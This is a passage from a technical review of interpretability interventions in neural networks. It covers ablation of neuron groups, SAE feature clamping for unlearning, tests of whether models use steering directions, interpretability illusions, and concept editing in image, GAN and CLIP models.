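Mean ablation, which replaces a component's activation with its average, has its own drawback because it removes variation that the model may need for other purposes. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) repeats this objection but still uses mean ablation. The choice of replacement value also affects published scores. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that the same circuit scored lower on faithfulness when the researchers replaced the other components' activations with values from other prompts instead of averages. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) repeats its main experiments with means as well as zeros to check that its findings don't depend on this choice.

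### Searching for groups of neurons

If several neurons share a job, researchers have to ablate them together to see what they do, but even pairs are too numerous to test one by one. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, narrow the search by looking for neurons that are repeatedly important on the same prompts. They call these groups communities, and find them in Llama 3.1 8B without specifying any behaviour in advance:

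1. For each of about 10 million prompts, they score each neuron at the last token by activation times gradient, with the log probability of the model's preferred next token as the output. They ignore the sign and keep the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer.
2. They link two neurons if both appear on these lists for at least five prompts, and much more often than their separate frequencies would predict.
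3. A clustering algorithm called Leiden divides the resulting graph into groups. They run it at six levels of detail and keep groups of up to 128 neurons. They set aside 17 "always on" neurons, each of which is on the lists for more than 20% of prompts.
4. They test the groups by ablation on another 10 million or so prompts.

Step 4 has three tests, which all set neurons to zero at the last token and measure the KL divergence from the unedited prediction. Each test can cover any subset of the layers that contain the group's neurons.

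| Test | Neurons set to zero | KL divergence needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Group necessity | The group's neurons in the tested layers | At least 0.7 |
| Layer necessity | All MLP neurons in those layers except the always-on ones | At least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | All MLP neurons in those layers except the group and the always-on ones | At most 0.2 |

*The three tests used by Shilov and colleagues. A group must pass all of them on the same prompt and in the same layers.*

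The layer test checks whether the MLP blocks in those layers matter for a prompt. If they don't, removing everything except the group will change little, and any group will look sufficient.

At least one group passed all three tests in at least one layer on 10.3% of the held-out prompts. Coverage fell to 8.7% when the same group had to pass in at least four layers, and to 3.3% for at least twelve. As a baseline, Shilov and colleagues shuffled neurons between groups within each layer, keeping the groups' sizes and how often each neuron appeared. The shuffled groups covered about 3% of prompts. The real groups therefore do much better than chance, but passing on a few prompts is weak evidence that a group's neurons belong together.

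Even a group that passes accounts only for what the MLP blocks in the tested layers contribute, because the attention blocks and all other layers still run normally. The method also covers only the last token, so it misses groups that work across several positions. The share of the model's behaviour that depends on small groups could therefore be higher than 10.3%.

Many of the groups do something easy to describe. One group of nine neurons chooses between "is" and "are" after "there", and another of eight helps add numbers. At one level of detail, an AI model classified 42.3% of the groups as completing common phrases and only 2.9% as concerning grammar. The grammar groups still accounted for 15.3% of the prompts that the classified groups covered, because the same grammatical choices come up so often.

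### Six neurons that follow "an"

One group of six neurons, each in a different layer between layers 2 and 14, makes the model choose a word that begins with a vowel after "an". Switching off these neurons changes the model's top continuation of "Diagnostic services play an" from "essential" to "crucial".

Shilov and colleagues tested the six neurons on 8,000 prompts ending in "an". Ablating only these six gave a median KL divergence of 4.99, while ablating six random neurons usually changed almost nothing. Ablating everything except these six and four always-on neurons, out of 86,016 MLP neurons in six layers, gave a median of 0.053. Zero ablation is therefore unlikely to be simply breaking the model, because removing nearly all the other MLP neurons in those layers barely changed the prediction.

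Removing everything in those layers except the four always-on neurons gave a median of 3.15, so it did less damage than removing the six alone. This may be because some of the other neurons make words that don't fit after "an" more likely, and the six normally outweigh them.

To see how the six work together, the researchers took 100 prompts on which the group had passed its tests. They switched off the other MLP neurons in the six layers, except the always-on ones, and then tried every combination of the six.

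| Neurons kept from the group | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| All except those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| All except those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| Only the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| None | 4.56 |

*Effect of removing members of the "an" group while the other MLP neurons in its layers, apart from the always-on ones, are off.*

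The neuron in layer 14 can produce most of the effect alone, yet removing it from the full group makes almost no difference. A researcher who ablated the six neurons one at a time in this set-up would have concluded that none of them mattered. Shilov and colleagues call this pattern redundant voting, in which the neurons contribute unequally to the same outcome and several combinations of them are enough to produce it.

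This kind of redundancy can occur without a backup that switches on. Suppose words beginning with a vowel would score 4 logits below other words without six neurons, each of which adds 2 to their score. With all six neurons, these words lead by 8 logits and have a probability of 99.97%. Removing one neuron leaves a lead of 6 and a probability of 99.8%. Removing all six leaves a probability of 1.8% and a KL divergence of about 4. All six neurons contribute equally, but removing any one barely changes the probabilities because the softmax is nearly saturated. The effect is clear in the logit difference, which falls from 8 to 6. A small KL divergence after a single ablation is therefore weak evidence that a neuron does nothing.

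Other groups are more fragile. A group of seven neurons in layers 23 to 27 helps the model copy a name from earlier in the text, such as "Delta" from the file name "Delta.exe". Under the same procedure, removing a single neuron in layer 23 raised the mean KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Ablating neurons one at a time would easily have found this neuron, so the method is better at finding behaviours that depend on a single critical component than those that several components share.

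### Removing knowledge by clamping features down

Ablating a learned feature can understate its role for the same reasons, so some researchers push features well below zero. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) studies the personas of Gemma 3 4B by adding and subtracting each feature's direction at twice its peak activation. The effects are easier to see than those of ablation, but a feature far below zero is outside its natural range.

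Unlearning aims to remove dangerous knowledge from a model while leaving the rest intact. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tested models on the biology part of WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark used as a proxy for knowledge useful in making weapons. They used only questions that a model answered correctly in all 24 possible orders of the options, to exclude lucky guesses.

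The main example is a feature in the original Gemma 2B that responds to text about evolution and natural selection. Setting the feature to zero had no effect on a question about antibiotic resistance in bats, and the model still gave the right answer a probability above 0.99. Clamping the feature to between −10 and −15 wherever it was active began to lower that probability. By about −20, the model was just as confident in a wrong answer. Scores on unrelated subjects held steady down to −30. The edit worked for 19 of the 24 possible orders of the answer options.

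Removing the feature's contribution had no effect, so the wrong answer at −20 must come from what the edit added. Farrell and colleagues tested whether the direction mattered by clamping random features whenever the biology features were active. In Gemma 2 2B, this removed much less knowledge than clamping the biology features and harmed performance on ordinary text more, which suggests that the biology directions have a specific effect. In the original Gemma 2B, random features worked about as well, so the edit may only have disrupted the model whenever biology came up.

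Clamping 10 to 20 features removed much of the tested knowledge from Gemma 2 2B. At similar levels of removal, clamping reduced accuracy on unrelated multiple-choice questions more than RMU, a method that retrains the model's weights to scramble its activations on dangerous text. However, clamping appeared to raise loss on ordinary web text less than RMU did.

*Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues, 2025) reported better results with two modified rules. One raises the activation threshold at which clamping starts. The other uses the biology features only as a trigger for clamping a feature associated with refusal.

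| Method | Dangerous biology (WMDP) | Other subjects (part of MMLU) |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 58.6% | 57.1% |
| RMU | 31.5% | 58.3% |
| Five biology features clamped to −300 | 29.9% | 55.2% |
| Refusal feature clamped to −500 | 27.2% | 53.5% |

*Accuracy of Gemma 2 2B, from Khoriaty and colleagues. Guessing gives 25%.*

Both rules removed more of the tested knowledge than RMU but lost some accuracy elsewhere, while RMU lost none. Khoriaty and colleagues combine the two results into one score, which is higher for the refusal rule (0.823) than for RMU (0.807). They note that the comparison may slightly favour clamping on subjects close to biology, because they used safe biology texts to choose the features but not to train RMU.

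The refusal rule came closest to chance on WMDP even though the feature it changes is unrelated to biology. This suggests that the biology features mainly detect the topic, and that a large push in some other direction then stops the model from answering. In a small adversarial test, the model edited this way produced gibberish, as did the RMU model. Such an edit may be enough to block an answer, but its effect is poor evidence that the clamped features held the knowledge.

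*AbsTopK* (2025) also clamps features to negative values, but it limits such damage by reporting the best removal score only among settings that keep MMLU accuracy above 0.99. This accuracy is presumably measured on questions that the unedited model answers correctly.

Switching off components with a hook leaves the knowledge in the weights, so anyone who can run the model without the hook can still get the original answers. *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* (2026) reports that suppressed behaviour can return even while the targeted features stay suppressed.

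## Testing whether the model uses the component that steers it

An edit can steer a behaviour that the model normally produces by other means, just as a push can move a car that normally runs on its engine. Che and Li therefore separate four claims about a component that are easy to confuse.

| Claim | Meaning | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Association | The component tracks a concept | It separates inputs with and without the concept on new data |
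| Control | Editing the component changes the behaviour | The predicted effect occurs at a known value, which researchers compare with the natural range |
| Sufficiency | The component's natural values are enough to produce the behaviour | Copying in a value from an input with the behaviour produces it on an input without it |
| Use | The model depends on the component | Removing the natural value weakens the behaviour, or restoring it after earlier damage brings the behaviour back |

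*The four claims and the evidence for each, adapted from Che and Li.*

Steering experiments usually test only the first two.

### Installation, removal and rescue

Che and Li test sufficiency and use on pairs of inputs. The behaviour is stronger on the target input $c_1$ than on the comparison input $c_0$. Let $Z_1$ and $Z_0$ be the component's natural values on the two inputs, and let $B_{ij}$ be the average strength of the behaviour when the model reads input $c_i$ with the component set to $Z_j$. The natural contrast is the difference between the unedited inputs:

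$$\Delta = B_{11} - B_{00}$$

Installation copies the target's value into the comparison input, which gives $B_{01}$. Removal copies the comparison's value into the target input, which gives $B_{10}$. Both are interchanges, and dividing their effects by the natural contrast gives their scores:

$$\text{installation} = \frac{B_{01} - B_{00}}{\Delta}, \qquad \text{removal} = \frac{B_{11} - B_{10}}{\Delta}$$

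Downstream rescue needs two edits to the target input. The first changes something earlier in the model, which alters both the component and the behaviour. The second restores the component to its natural value while the first edit stays in place. If $B_U$ is the average behaviour after the first edit and $B_{U+R}$ the average after both, then

$$\text{rescue} = \frac{B_{U+R} - B_U}{B_{11} - B_U}$$

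The installation score measures sufficiency, and the larger of the removal and rescue scores measures use. Che and Li take the larger because either test can miss a component that the model uses. Removal can miss it when other components carry the same information, and rescue can miss it when the model needs several components together.

The clearest positive result comes from features that Marks and colleagues linked to subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M. Che and Li edited 147 of these features at once across six layers, using 232 pairs of sentence openings such as "The nurse" and "The nurses". Che and Li chose new nouns because the original test examples mostly repeated the material that Marks and colleagues had used to label the features.

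| Input and edit | Logit of singular verb minus logit of plural verb |
|---|---|
| Plural subject, no edit | −3.21 |
| Plural subject, singular values installed | 3.71 |
| Singular subject, no edit | 4.10 |
| Singular subject, plural values copied in | −2.85 |
| Singular subject, earlier edit only | 2.89 |
| Singular subject, earlier edit, features restored | 3.95 |

*Average effects of editing the agreement features, from Che and Li.*

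The natural contrast is 4.10 − (−3.21), or about 7.32 when calculated from the unrounded values. Installation moves the logit difference by 6.93 and removal moves it by 6.96, so both score 0.95. The earlier edit lowers the difference by 1.21, and restoring the features recovers 1.06 of that, for a rescue score of 0.88. The rescue test is the least demanding of the three here because the earlier edit lowered the difference only modestly.

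### The features for familiar and unfamiliar names

Che and Li got a very different result in their main case. Ferrando and colleagues had found two SAE features in Gemma 2 2B that respond to the names of films, cities, songs and basketball players. One is more active when the model can answer questions about the name, and the other, the unknown-entity feature, is more active when it can't. Turning up the unknown-entity feature makes the chat version of the model decline to answer, for example by saying that it doesn't know, which Che and Li call knowledge abstention.

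They first confirmed the evidence for association and control. The known-entity feature separated the two kinds of name with a score of 0.874 and the unknown-entity feature with a score of 0.745, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding the unknown-entity direction, multiplied by 400, from the name to the end of the prompt raised the abstention rate from 33% to 79% on 400 questions about unfamiliar names.

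This edit raised the feature's reading to about 118, while the highest reading without an edit was 31.7 on a second set of 400 questions. When Che and Li set the feature to 15.5, near the top of its usual range, at the last token of the name, abstention rose by 1.5 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Setting it to about 118 at the same token raised abstention by 12 points.

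Interchange gave similar results. Che and Li matched 148 questions about known names with questions of the same type about unknown names. The model abstained on 30% of the first group and 58% of the second. Installing the unknown-entity feature's natural values reproduced only 0.12 of this contrast, and removing them eliminated 0.07. For the known-entity feature, the figures were 0.05 and 0.20. These estimates are imprecise. The 95% interval for the 0.12 runs from −0.10 to 0.34, so the unknown-entity feature probably doesn't account for most of the contrast, but it could still contribute modestly. Che and Li did not test rescue for either feature.

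They also compared pairs of questions that differ only in whether they use a common or rare name for the same thing, such as "What genre is *Battlefield Play4Free*?" and "What genre is BFP4F?" Using the common name raised accuracy by 11.2 points. Copying the entire residual-stream vector at the name from the common-name prompt into the rare-name prompt raised accuracy by 10.6 points, but copying only the known-entity feature's value lowered it by 0.2 points. The vector at that layer and token therefore contained the useful information, but this feature alone did not.

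A weak result could also mean that this kind of experiment can't detect the effects of edits within the natural range. Che and Li checked this with a direction associated with refusing instructions. Setting it to its average value on refusals raised the refusal rate by 29 points, so the method can detect an effect at natural values.

### Opposite results in Llama and Gemma

The SAE may have failed to isolate familiarity even though the model represents it, so Che and Li also tested a direction computed without an SAE, the difference between average activations on known and unknown names. They did this at layer 15 of both Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B.

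| Component | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement features, written along decoder directions | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Agreement features, written to match the encoder's readings | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.56 |
| Llama familiarity direction | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Gemma familiarity direction | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Gemma unknown-entity feature | 0.12 | 0.07 | – |
| Gemma known-entity feature | 0.05 | 0.20 | – |

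*Scores for sufficiency and use, from Che and Li.*

In Llama, installing the direction's values from unknown names raised abstention on known names from 30% to 70%, close to the 75% for unknown names. Removing them from unknown names lowered abstention only from 75% to 72%. Other parts of the model may carry the same information, or later layers may make up for the loss through self-repair. In Gemma, removal lowered abstention on unknown names from 58% to 41%, while installation raised it on known names only from 30% to 38%. This pattern is expected if abstention depends on both the direction and something else.

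A researcher who tested only installation would have concluded that the direction matters in Llama but hardly matters in Gemma, and one who tested only removal would have concluded the opposite. The rescue scores are less certain because they depend on few answers. In Gemma, the earlier edit reduced abstentions by 22, and restoring the direction brought back only two.

### Effects of the update rule and the edited tokens

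The two rows for the agreement features differ only in the update rule. Installation and rescue scores were lower with the rule that matches the encoder's readings than with the rule that writes along the decoder directions.

Counting only how often the model preferred the right verb would have hidden this difference. After installation, it did so on 229 of 232 pairs with the decoder rule and on 230 with the encoder rule. But the logit difference, which measures the strength of that preference, was off from its natural value by an average of 0.60 with the decoder rule and 1.48 with the encoder rule.

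The choice of which tokens to edit mattered at least as much in the familiarity experiments. At a reading of about 118, abstention rose by 12 points when Che and Li edited only the last token of the name, and by 46 points when the steering continued to the end of the prompt. The two experiments used different questions from the same pool, but most of the published effect probably came from editing the later tokens. Che and Li conclude that a result applies only to the combination of component, layer, tokens, update rule and behavioural measure that produced it.

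### How an edit can create its own pathway

Even an interchange can succeed for the wrong reason. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that copies its input $x$ to its output $y$ through three hidden units:

$$h = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$$

Only the third unit affects the output on real inputs. The first varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but is always zero on real inputs.

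Suppose the network's input is 1, and a researcher edits the hidden state along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which combines the disconnected and dormant units, so that its component there matches the one for an input of 5. The hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The edit used the variation in the disconnected unit to switch on the dormant one, while the third unit kept its original value. Someone who saw only the output could mistake it for proof that the direction carries the input through the network.

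Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small, on the task of choosing "Mary" rather than "John". They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that an interchange along it produces a desired output. An interchange along a direction in one MLP block's hidden layer reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7% on average. The reduction fell to 13.5% when they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the block's output. Copying the entire hidden layer slightly strengthened the correct answer, which is hard to explain if that layer normally supplies the information.

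MLP blocks are prone to this because many combinations of neurons have outgoing vectors that cancel. In GPT-2 small, each block has 3,072 neurons that write to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden layer have no effect on the block's output. The residual stream is less prone to this because it carries everything that earlier layers have added at a token position. A direction that DAS found in the residual stream kept most of its effect after the same check. Che and Li also edit the residual stream, so this particular construction doesn't undermine their tests.

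### The dispute over the illusion

Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argue that real activations also vary in ways that have no effect on the output, so a genuine representation can include a disconnected part. The model may still use a direction that loses its effect without this part.

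They support this with the same toy network. The third unit's direction is (0, 0, 1), and removing its disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Copying along this shorter vector changes the output from 1 to only 1.8, so the check seems to reject the one direction the network uses. But this result depends on leaving the vector short. Makelov and colleagues define interchange for directions of length one, and when the remaining part is rescaled to that length, it gives the full output of 5. The remaining part of the illusory direction also gives 5, because a network with a single output has only one direction that matters. The toy network is therefore too small to show whether the check works.

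The reply's criticisms of the experiments are stronger. In the GPT-2 case, the interchange changed which name the model rated more likely only 4.2% of the time, and Wu and colleagues consider this a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a partial shift matters because several components usually contribute to the same choice. They also found directions that changed a fact in the larger GPT-2 XL, such as the city where the model places the Eiffel Tower. However, they trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts, so the training may have found a direction that only produces that one answer.

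Finding no effect from the whole hidden layer remains good evidence for an illusion in the GPT-2 case. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the layer could instead contain two signals that normally cancel, but they find this implausible for so many MLP layers.

### How common are hidden pathways?

Simple addition can cause the same problem as directions trained with DAS, as Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show with an example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. A small network recognizes class A with two of its three hidden units. Adding the average difference between classes A and B to one input from class B makes the network answer "A", but only by switching on the third unit, which is inactive on all natural inputs. They also found that three common methods, including replacing activations with SAE reconstructions, produce activations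 outside the natural distribution. This can be harmless if later layers ignore the difference. Whether it matters also depends on the claim the experiment is meant to support.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested how easily interventions activate such pathways by planting some in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models' answers did not change, but they could become active when an edit pushed later layers into an unusual state. Liu and Chen could then switch the pathways off to see whether the edit still worked.

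DAS often found the planted pathways. When the pathways caused unusual activity in individual neurons, between 81% and 100% of its successes in a pronoun task (choosing "he" or "she") relied mainly on them. In a subject-verb agreement task, the share ranged from under 1% in GPT-2 to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. Checking whether the edited activation looked natural did not help identify these cases. In the pronoun task, edits that worked through a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural activations than edits that worked through the model's own computation.

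Liu and Chen had more success with a check on later layers. They rerun the edited model while holding each later neuron within the range it shows on natural inputs that lead to the same answer. If the model's preference for that answer shrinks, the edit relied on unusual activity. In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied heavily on such activity. The main exception came from Qwen2.5-7B when DAS could not use the main directions of variation. About 30% of DAS's successes on the agreement task then looked suspicious, though Liu and Chen can't confirm that these used a hidden pathway.

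The same check caught 80% to 94% of successes that came through planted pathways that pushed individual neurons out of range. It caught at most 2.6% when every neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unusual. The low rate in unmodified models is therefore good evidence that hidden pathways that push individual neurons out of range are rare in these tasks, but almost no evidence about pathways that rely on unusual combinations. The experiments also edited whole activations and directions, not single SAE features.

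### Matched random controls

A large edit might change a model's behaviour simply because it disrupts the model. To rule this out, researchers compare it with a random edit of the same size. If the real edit changes the activation by the vector $\Delta x$, the control is

$$x'_{\text{random}} = x + \|\Delta x\|\, r$$

where $r$ is a random direction of length one. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, used this control on a direction that separates English from Chinese text in Qwen 3.5-2B. Steering towards Chinese at layer 18 produced text in which 99.4% of the characters were Chinese, compared with 2.7% for random edits of equal length. Steering towards English lowered the share of Chinese characters to 0.1%, while the random edits left it at 86.6%, near its normal level of 89%.

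The language direction clearly has a specific effect. But a random direction is a weak baseline because, in a space with 2,048 dimensions, it is nearly perpendicular to any particular meaningful direction. The language direction would also outperform a random one if it acted through a hidden pathway that responds only to that direction.

As a stricter control, Che and Li compared the agreement features with random sets of the same number of real features, active about equally often. Editing the random sets changed the logit difference by only 0.28 to 0.65, compared with about 7 for the agreement features. The agreement edit was about twice as large, but this is unlikely to explain a more than tenfold difference in effect.

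### Testing supposed reasoning features

Some interpretations fail even the test of association. Researchers often look for reasoning features by comparing activations on written step-by-step reasoning with activations on ordinary text. But the two kinds of text also differ in style, so a feature that responds only to phrases like "wait" or "let's break down" can score well. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, using the 100 highest-scoring features from each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset.

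In the first test, a few words or short phrases that strongly activate a feature were inserted into text without any reasoning. Between 45% and 90% of the features in each set became measurably more active, though some only slightly. Across the three models in the main analysis, the share of features with a large effect ranged from 23% to 66%.

Ma and colleagues then examined 248 of the features that had not responded to inserted words. The language model Gemini 3 Pro proposed what each feature detects and tried to write two kinds of counterexample. One was text without reasoning that activated the feature to more than half its highest level on the original reasoning samples. The other was a paraphrase that kept the reasoning but reduced the activation to under 5% of that level. None of the features passed this test, and many responded to formal phrases such as "We are given" or to announcements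 of a plan.

This is strong evidence that a difference in activation isn't enough to justify calling these features "reasoning" features. The test is strict, though, because the language model had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples. The result would be easier to judge if we knew how often features with well-established meanings pass the same test. Ma and colleagues also point out that reasoning could be spread over many features, which tests of single features would miss.

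A small steering test amplified three of the features in Gemma 3 12B. None improved accuracy on either of two difficult benchmarks, and two lowered it on both. Even an improvement would not have shown that a feature represents reasoning, because making a model write "wait" more often can change how it works through a problem. This may help explain how Fang and colleagues improved accuracy by steering with features chosen for their effect on words typical of reasoning.

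### When control is enough

Steering does establish control, which is enough for some purposes. A developer who wants replies in Chinese has little reason to care if the model normally uses the same direction to choose its language. In Srivastav's experiments on Qwen 3.5-2B, a prompt alone produced the right language in 83% of cases, steering alone in 90%, and both together in 95%. But the developer does need to know what else steering changes. On 200 school science questions, moderate steering made the model reason in Chinese 98% of the time but lowered its accuracy from 92% to 80.5%, mostly because some replies lacked a valid final answer. With strong steering, none of the replies had a valid final answer.

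Low scores for sufficiency and use limit the evidence for a claim about a feature, but Che and Li stress that they don't rule out other causal roles. A feature might contribute as part of a group, and their positive case involved 147 features edited together in six layers, while the familiarity features were edited one at a time. The agreement pairs also differ only in grammatical number, while each familiarity pair involves two different people or things. These differences make it unclear how much of the gap comes from the features themselves.

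The mechanism matters more when someone wants to rely on an edit in situations they haven't tested. Grant and colleagues extend their small network to show how an edit can fail in a new context. The same edit gives the expected answer in one context but, in another, produces an unrelated third answer that neither the edit nor the context would produce alone. They recommend testing interventions in varied contexts, though it isn't possible to test every context.

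## Interventions in image, image-generating and protein models

Researchers who steer a language model often need another language model to judge the resulting text. Image and protein models allow more direct checks. A classifier's answer is right or wrong, a program can count the tree pixels in a picture, and software can search a protein sequence for a known pattern.

### Switching off units in a scene classifier

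Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, studied a convolutional network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Each neuron (or "unit") in a convolutional network applies the same filter at every position in the image, so its activation is a map instead of a single number. They compared these maps with the output of a segmentation model, a separate network that marks which pixels belong to which object. Many of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer matched objects such as aeroplanes, although the training labels named only scenes.

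They then set units to zero and measured how accurately the network could still tell one kind of scene from all the others. They ranked the units by their effect on this accuracy for training images and tested the ranking on new images. For ski resorts, the four most important units respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees.

| Units switched off | Ski resorts against other scenes (chance 50%) | All 365 scenes (chance 0.27%) |
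|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

*Accuracy of the scene classifier, from Bau and colleagues.*

The 20 units were therefore necessary for recognizing ski resorts and nearly sufficient within their layer. Results for the other scenes were similar. On average, switching off a scene's 20 most important units lowered its accuracy to 53.0%, while switching off the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 percentage points.

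The edit was narrow but affected other scenes. Overall accuracy fell by 0.7 points, or about 250 of the 36,500 test images, and only 100 of the test images show ski resorts. The experiment tests the units' importance better than it tests their labels, because Bau and colleagues chose the units by their effect and looked at the labels afterwards.

Further evidence came from adversarial attacks, which change an image imperceptibly so that the network misclassifies it. When an attack made the network classify a ski resort as a bedroom, units for snow, mountains, houses and trees became less active and units for beds became more active. Across 1,000 attacked images, the units that changed most were those that ablation had identified as important.

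### Removing trees and adding doors

Two years earlier, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, had edited generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to turn random numbers into realistic pictures. If a group of units produces trees, switching it off should remove trees and switching it on should add them. With $s(x)$ as the share of an image that the segmentation model marks as the object, they measured

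$$\text{effect} = \mathbb{E}\,[s(x_{\text{on}})] - \mathbb{E}\,[s(x_{\text{off}})]$$

averaged over many images and positions, and scaled so that rare and common objects are comparable.

Bau and colleagues (2020) switched off 20 units associated with trees in a network that generates images of churches, which reduced tree pixels by 53.3% over 10,000 images. The buildings remained, and the network filled in walls and windows where trees had stood in front of them.

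Some objects were harder to remove. In conference rooms, switching off 20 units per object removed most people, curtains and windows, but only made tables and chairs smaller or sparser. Bau and colleagues suggest that chairs define a conference room, so the generator has learned no alternative to drawing them. Redundancy could also explain this. They found 65 units that matched sofas in a living-room generator, so switching off 20 may leave many others that can draw the object.

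Whether an edit adds an object to an image depends on the surroundings. Bau and colleagues switched on 20 door units at one position at a time. On a building, especially where there was already a window, this produced a door whose size and style suited the building. In the sky or on a tree, it produced almost no doors. The change spread through the later layers in both cases, but it affected the last layers less near trees and sky. The researchers could not explain how those layers suppress the change.

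Activating the door units therefore makes a door more likely only where the rest of the picture allows one. This is evidence that the model has parts researchers can identify, but not that those parts work independently. Clamping the Golden Gate Bridge feature, by contrast, brought the bridge into replies where it did not belong. This contrast may not reflect a difference between image and language models, because the bridge feature was set to 10 times its observed maximum, while the door units were set to high values that they also reach in ordinary images.

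Some units produce visible flaws, and the researchers found 20 of them by eye in about 10 minutes. On images that strongly activated these units, switching them off lowered the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far a set of generated images is from real ones, from 43.16 to 27.14. Switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17. People judged the repaired images more realistic than the originals 72.4% of the time, compared with 49.9% for the random edit.

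A segmentation model gives a more specific measurement than a language model that rates whether a text is "about" trees, but it makes mistakes. It detected sky, ground and buildings in distorted bedroom pictures from an older GAN. An edit that damages an image could therefore appear to add or remove an object. Bau and colleagues used the same segmentation model to choose the units and to measure their effects, so its errors could influence both steps. People who checked 154 of its unit labels rated 96% accurate.

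### Steering CLIP

CLIP scores how well an image matches a piece of text, so it can classify a picture by comparing it with a list of words. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, tested how many learned features can control this match. They clamped each feature to 150 across the whole image, a value beyond which nothing further changed, and recorded CLIP's probabilities for 5,000 words. Their measure of steerability amounts to

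$$S_f = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{w} \big(\tilde{P}_i(w) - P_i(w)\big)^2$$

where $P_i(w)$ and $\tilde{P}_i(w)$ are the probabilities of word $w$ for image $i$ before and after the edit. A feature that moves all the probability to one previously unlikely word scores about 1, and one that spreads it evenly over ten such words scores about 0.1.

In the deeper layers, typically 10% to 15% of features scored above 0.1. In layer 11, 1,322 of the 12,000 features tested did, and about 100 of these moved all the probability to a single concept, such as "dragon". The score doesn't depend on whether the favoured words are related or fit the feature's label, so a feature that promoted "carrot" and "organization" equally would score 0.5. The share of features with a predictable effect could therefore be smaller than the 10–15% with a concentrated effect.

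Joseph and colleagues also report that features gave access to more than ten times as many concepts as neurons, about 550 words compared with 50. They sampled a quarter of each, but the SAE has 49,152 features, while the "neurons" appear to be the 768 coordinates of the residual stream. They therefore found roughly one word for every 22 sampled features and one for every four sampled coordinates. Features gave access to more concepts because there are more of them, and the comparison doesn't show that a typical feature steers better than a typical coordinate.

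They then ablated features to correct known errors. CLIP relies partly on blond hair to judge whether a celebrity is male or female. Ablating features linked to blond hair in the best layers raised accuracy for the lowest-accuracy group from 77.8% to 81.1%, and raised overall accuracy slightly. The published percentages fit a group of 180 images, in which case the gain would be six images. On bird pictures with misleading backgrounds, accuracy for the worst group rose only from 22.4% to 24.6%.

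The clearest success was against typographic attacks, in which someone writes a word such as "tiger" on a picture and CLIP classifies the picture by that word. Joseph and colleagues compared the activations on normal and attacked images, then ablated 495 features that were more active on the attacked images or had directions similar to those of such features.

| Test set | No defence | Features ablated | Defense-Prefix | Both |
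|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTA-100 | 66% | 72% | 73% | 73% |
| PAINT | 63% | 67% | 66% | 67% |
| Materzyńska and colleagues | 54% | 79% | 83% | 88% |

*CLIP's accuracy on images with misleading text, from Joseph and colleagues. Defense-Prefix is a rival method that adds a trained token before each class name.*

The edit had the predicted effect and lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs by only 0.7 points, but it was the better method on just one of the three test sets. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) reports that feature steering can also improve CLIP's ordinary classification without labelled examples. Steering raised accuracy on three datasets in a larger CLIP model, but by less than in a smaller one.

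Steering can also help researchers name features. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) give a vision-language model an empty image, turn up one feature in its image encoder and ask the model to describe the image. The resulting explanation is based on the feature's effect on the output, whereas the usual labels are based on the images that activate the feature. Combining both kinds of evidence gave the best explanations. This method again relies on a language model to describe the feature, and larger language models gave better explanations.

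### Removing a concept from a diffusion model

Most current image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it over many steps, so an edit has to work throughout this process. *SAeUron* (2025) therefore trains an SAE on activations from every step of Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model. Each training sample is the activation at one position, which corresponds to one patch of the image. To remove a concept, the method selects the features that matter most for it and edits them while the model generates the image. This should remove the concept and preserve the rest of the image.

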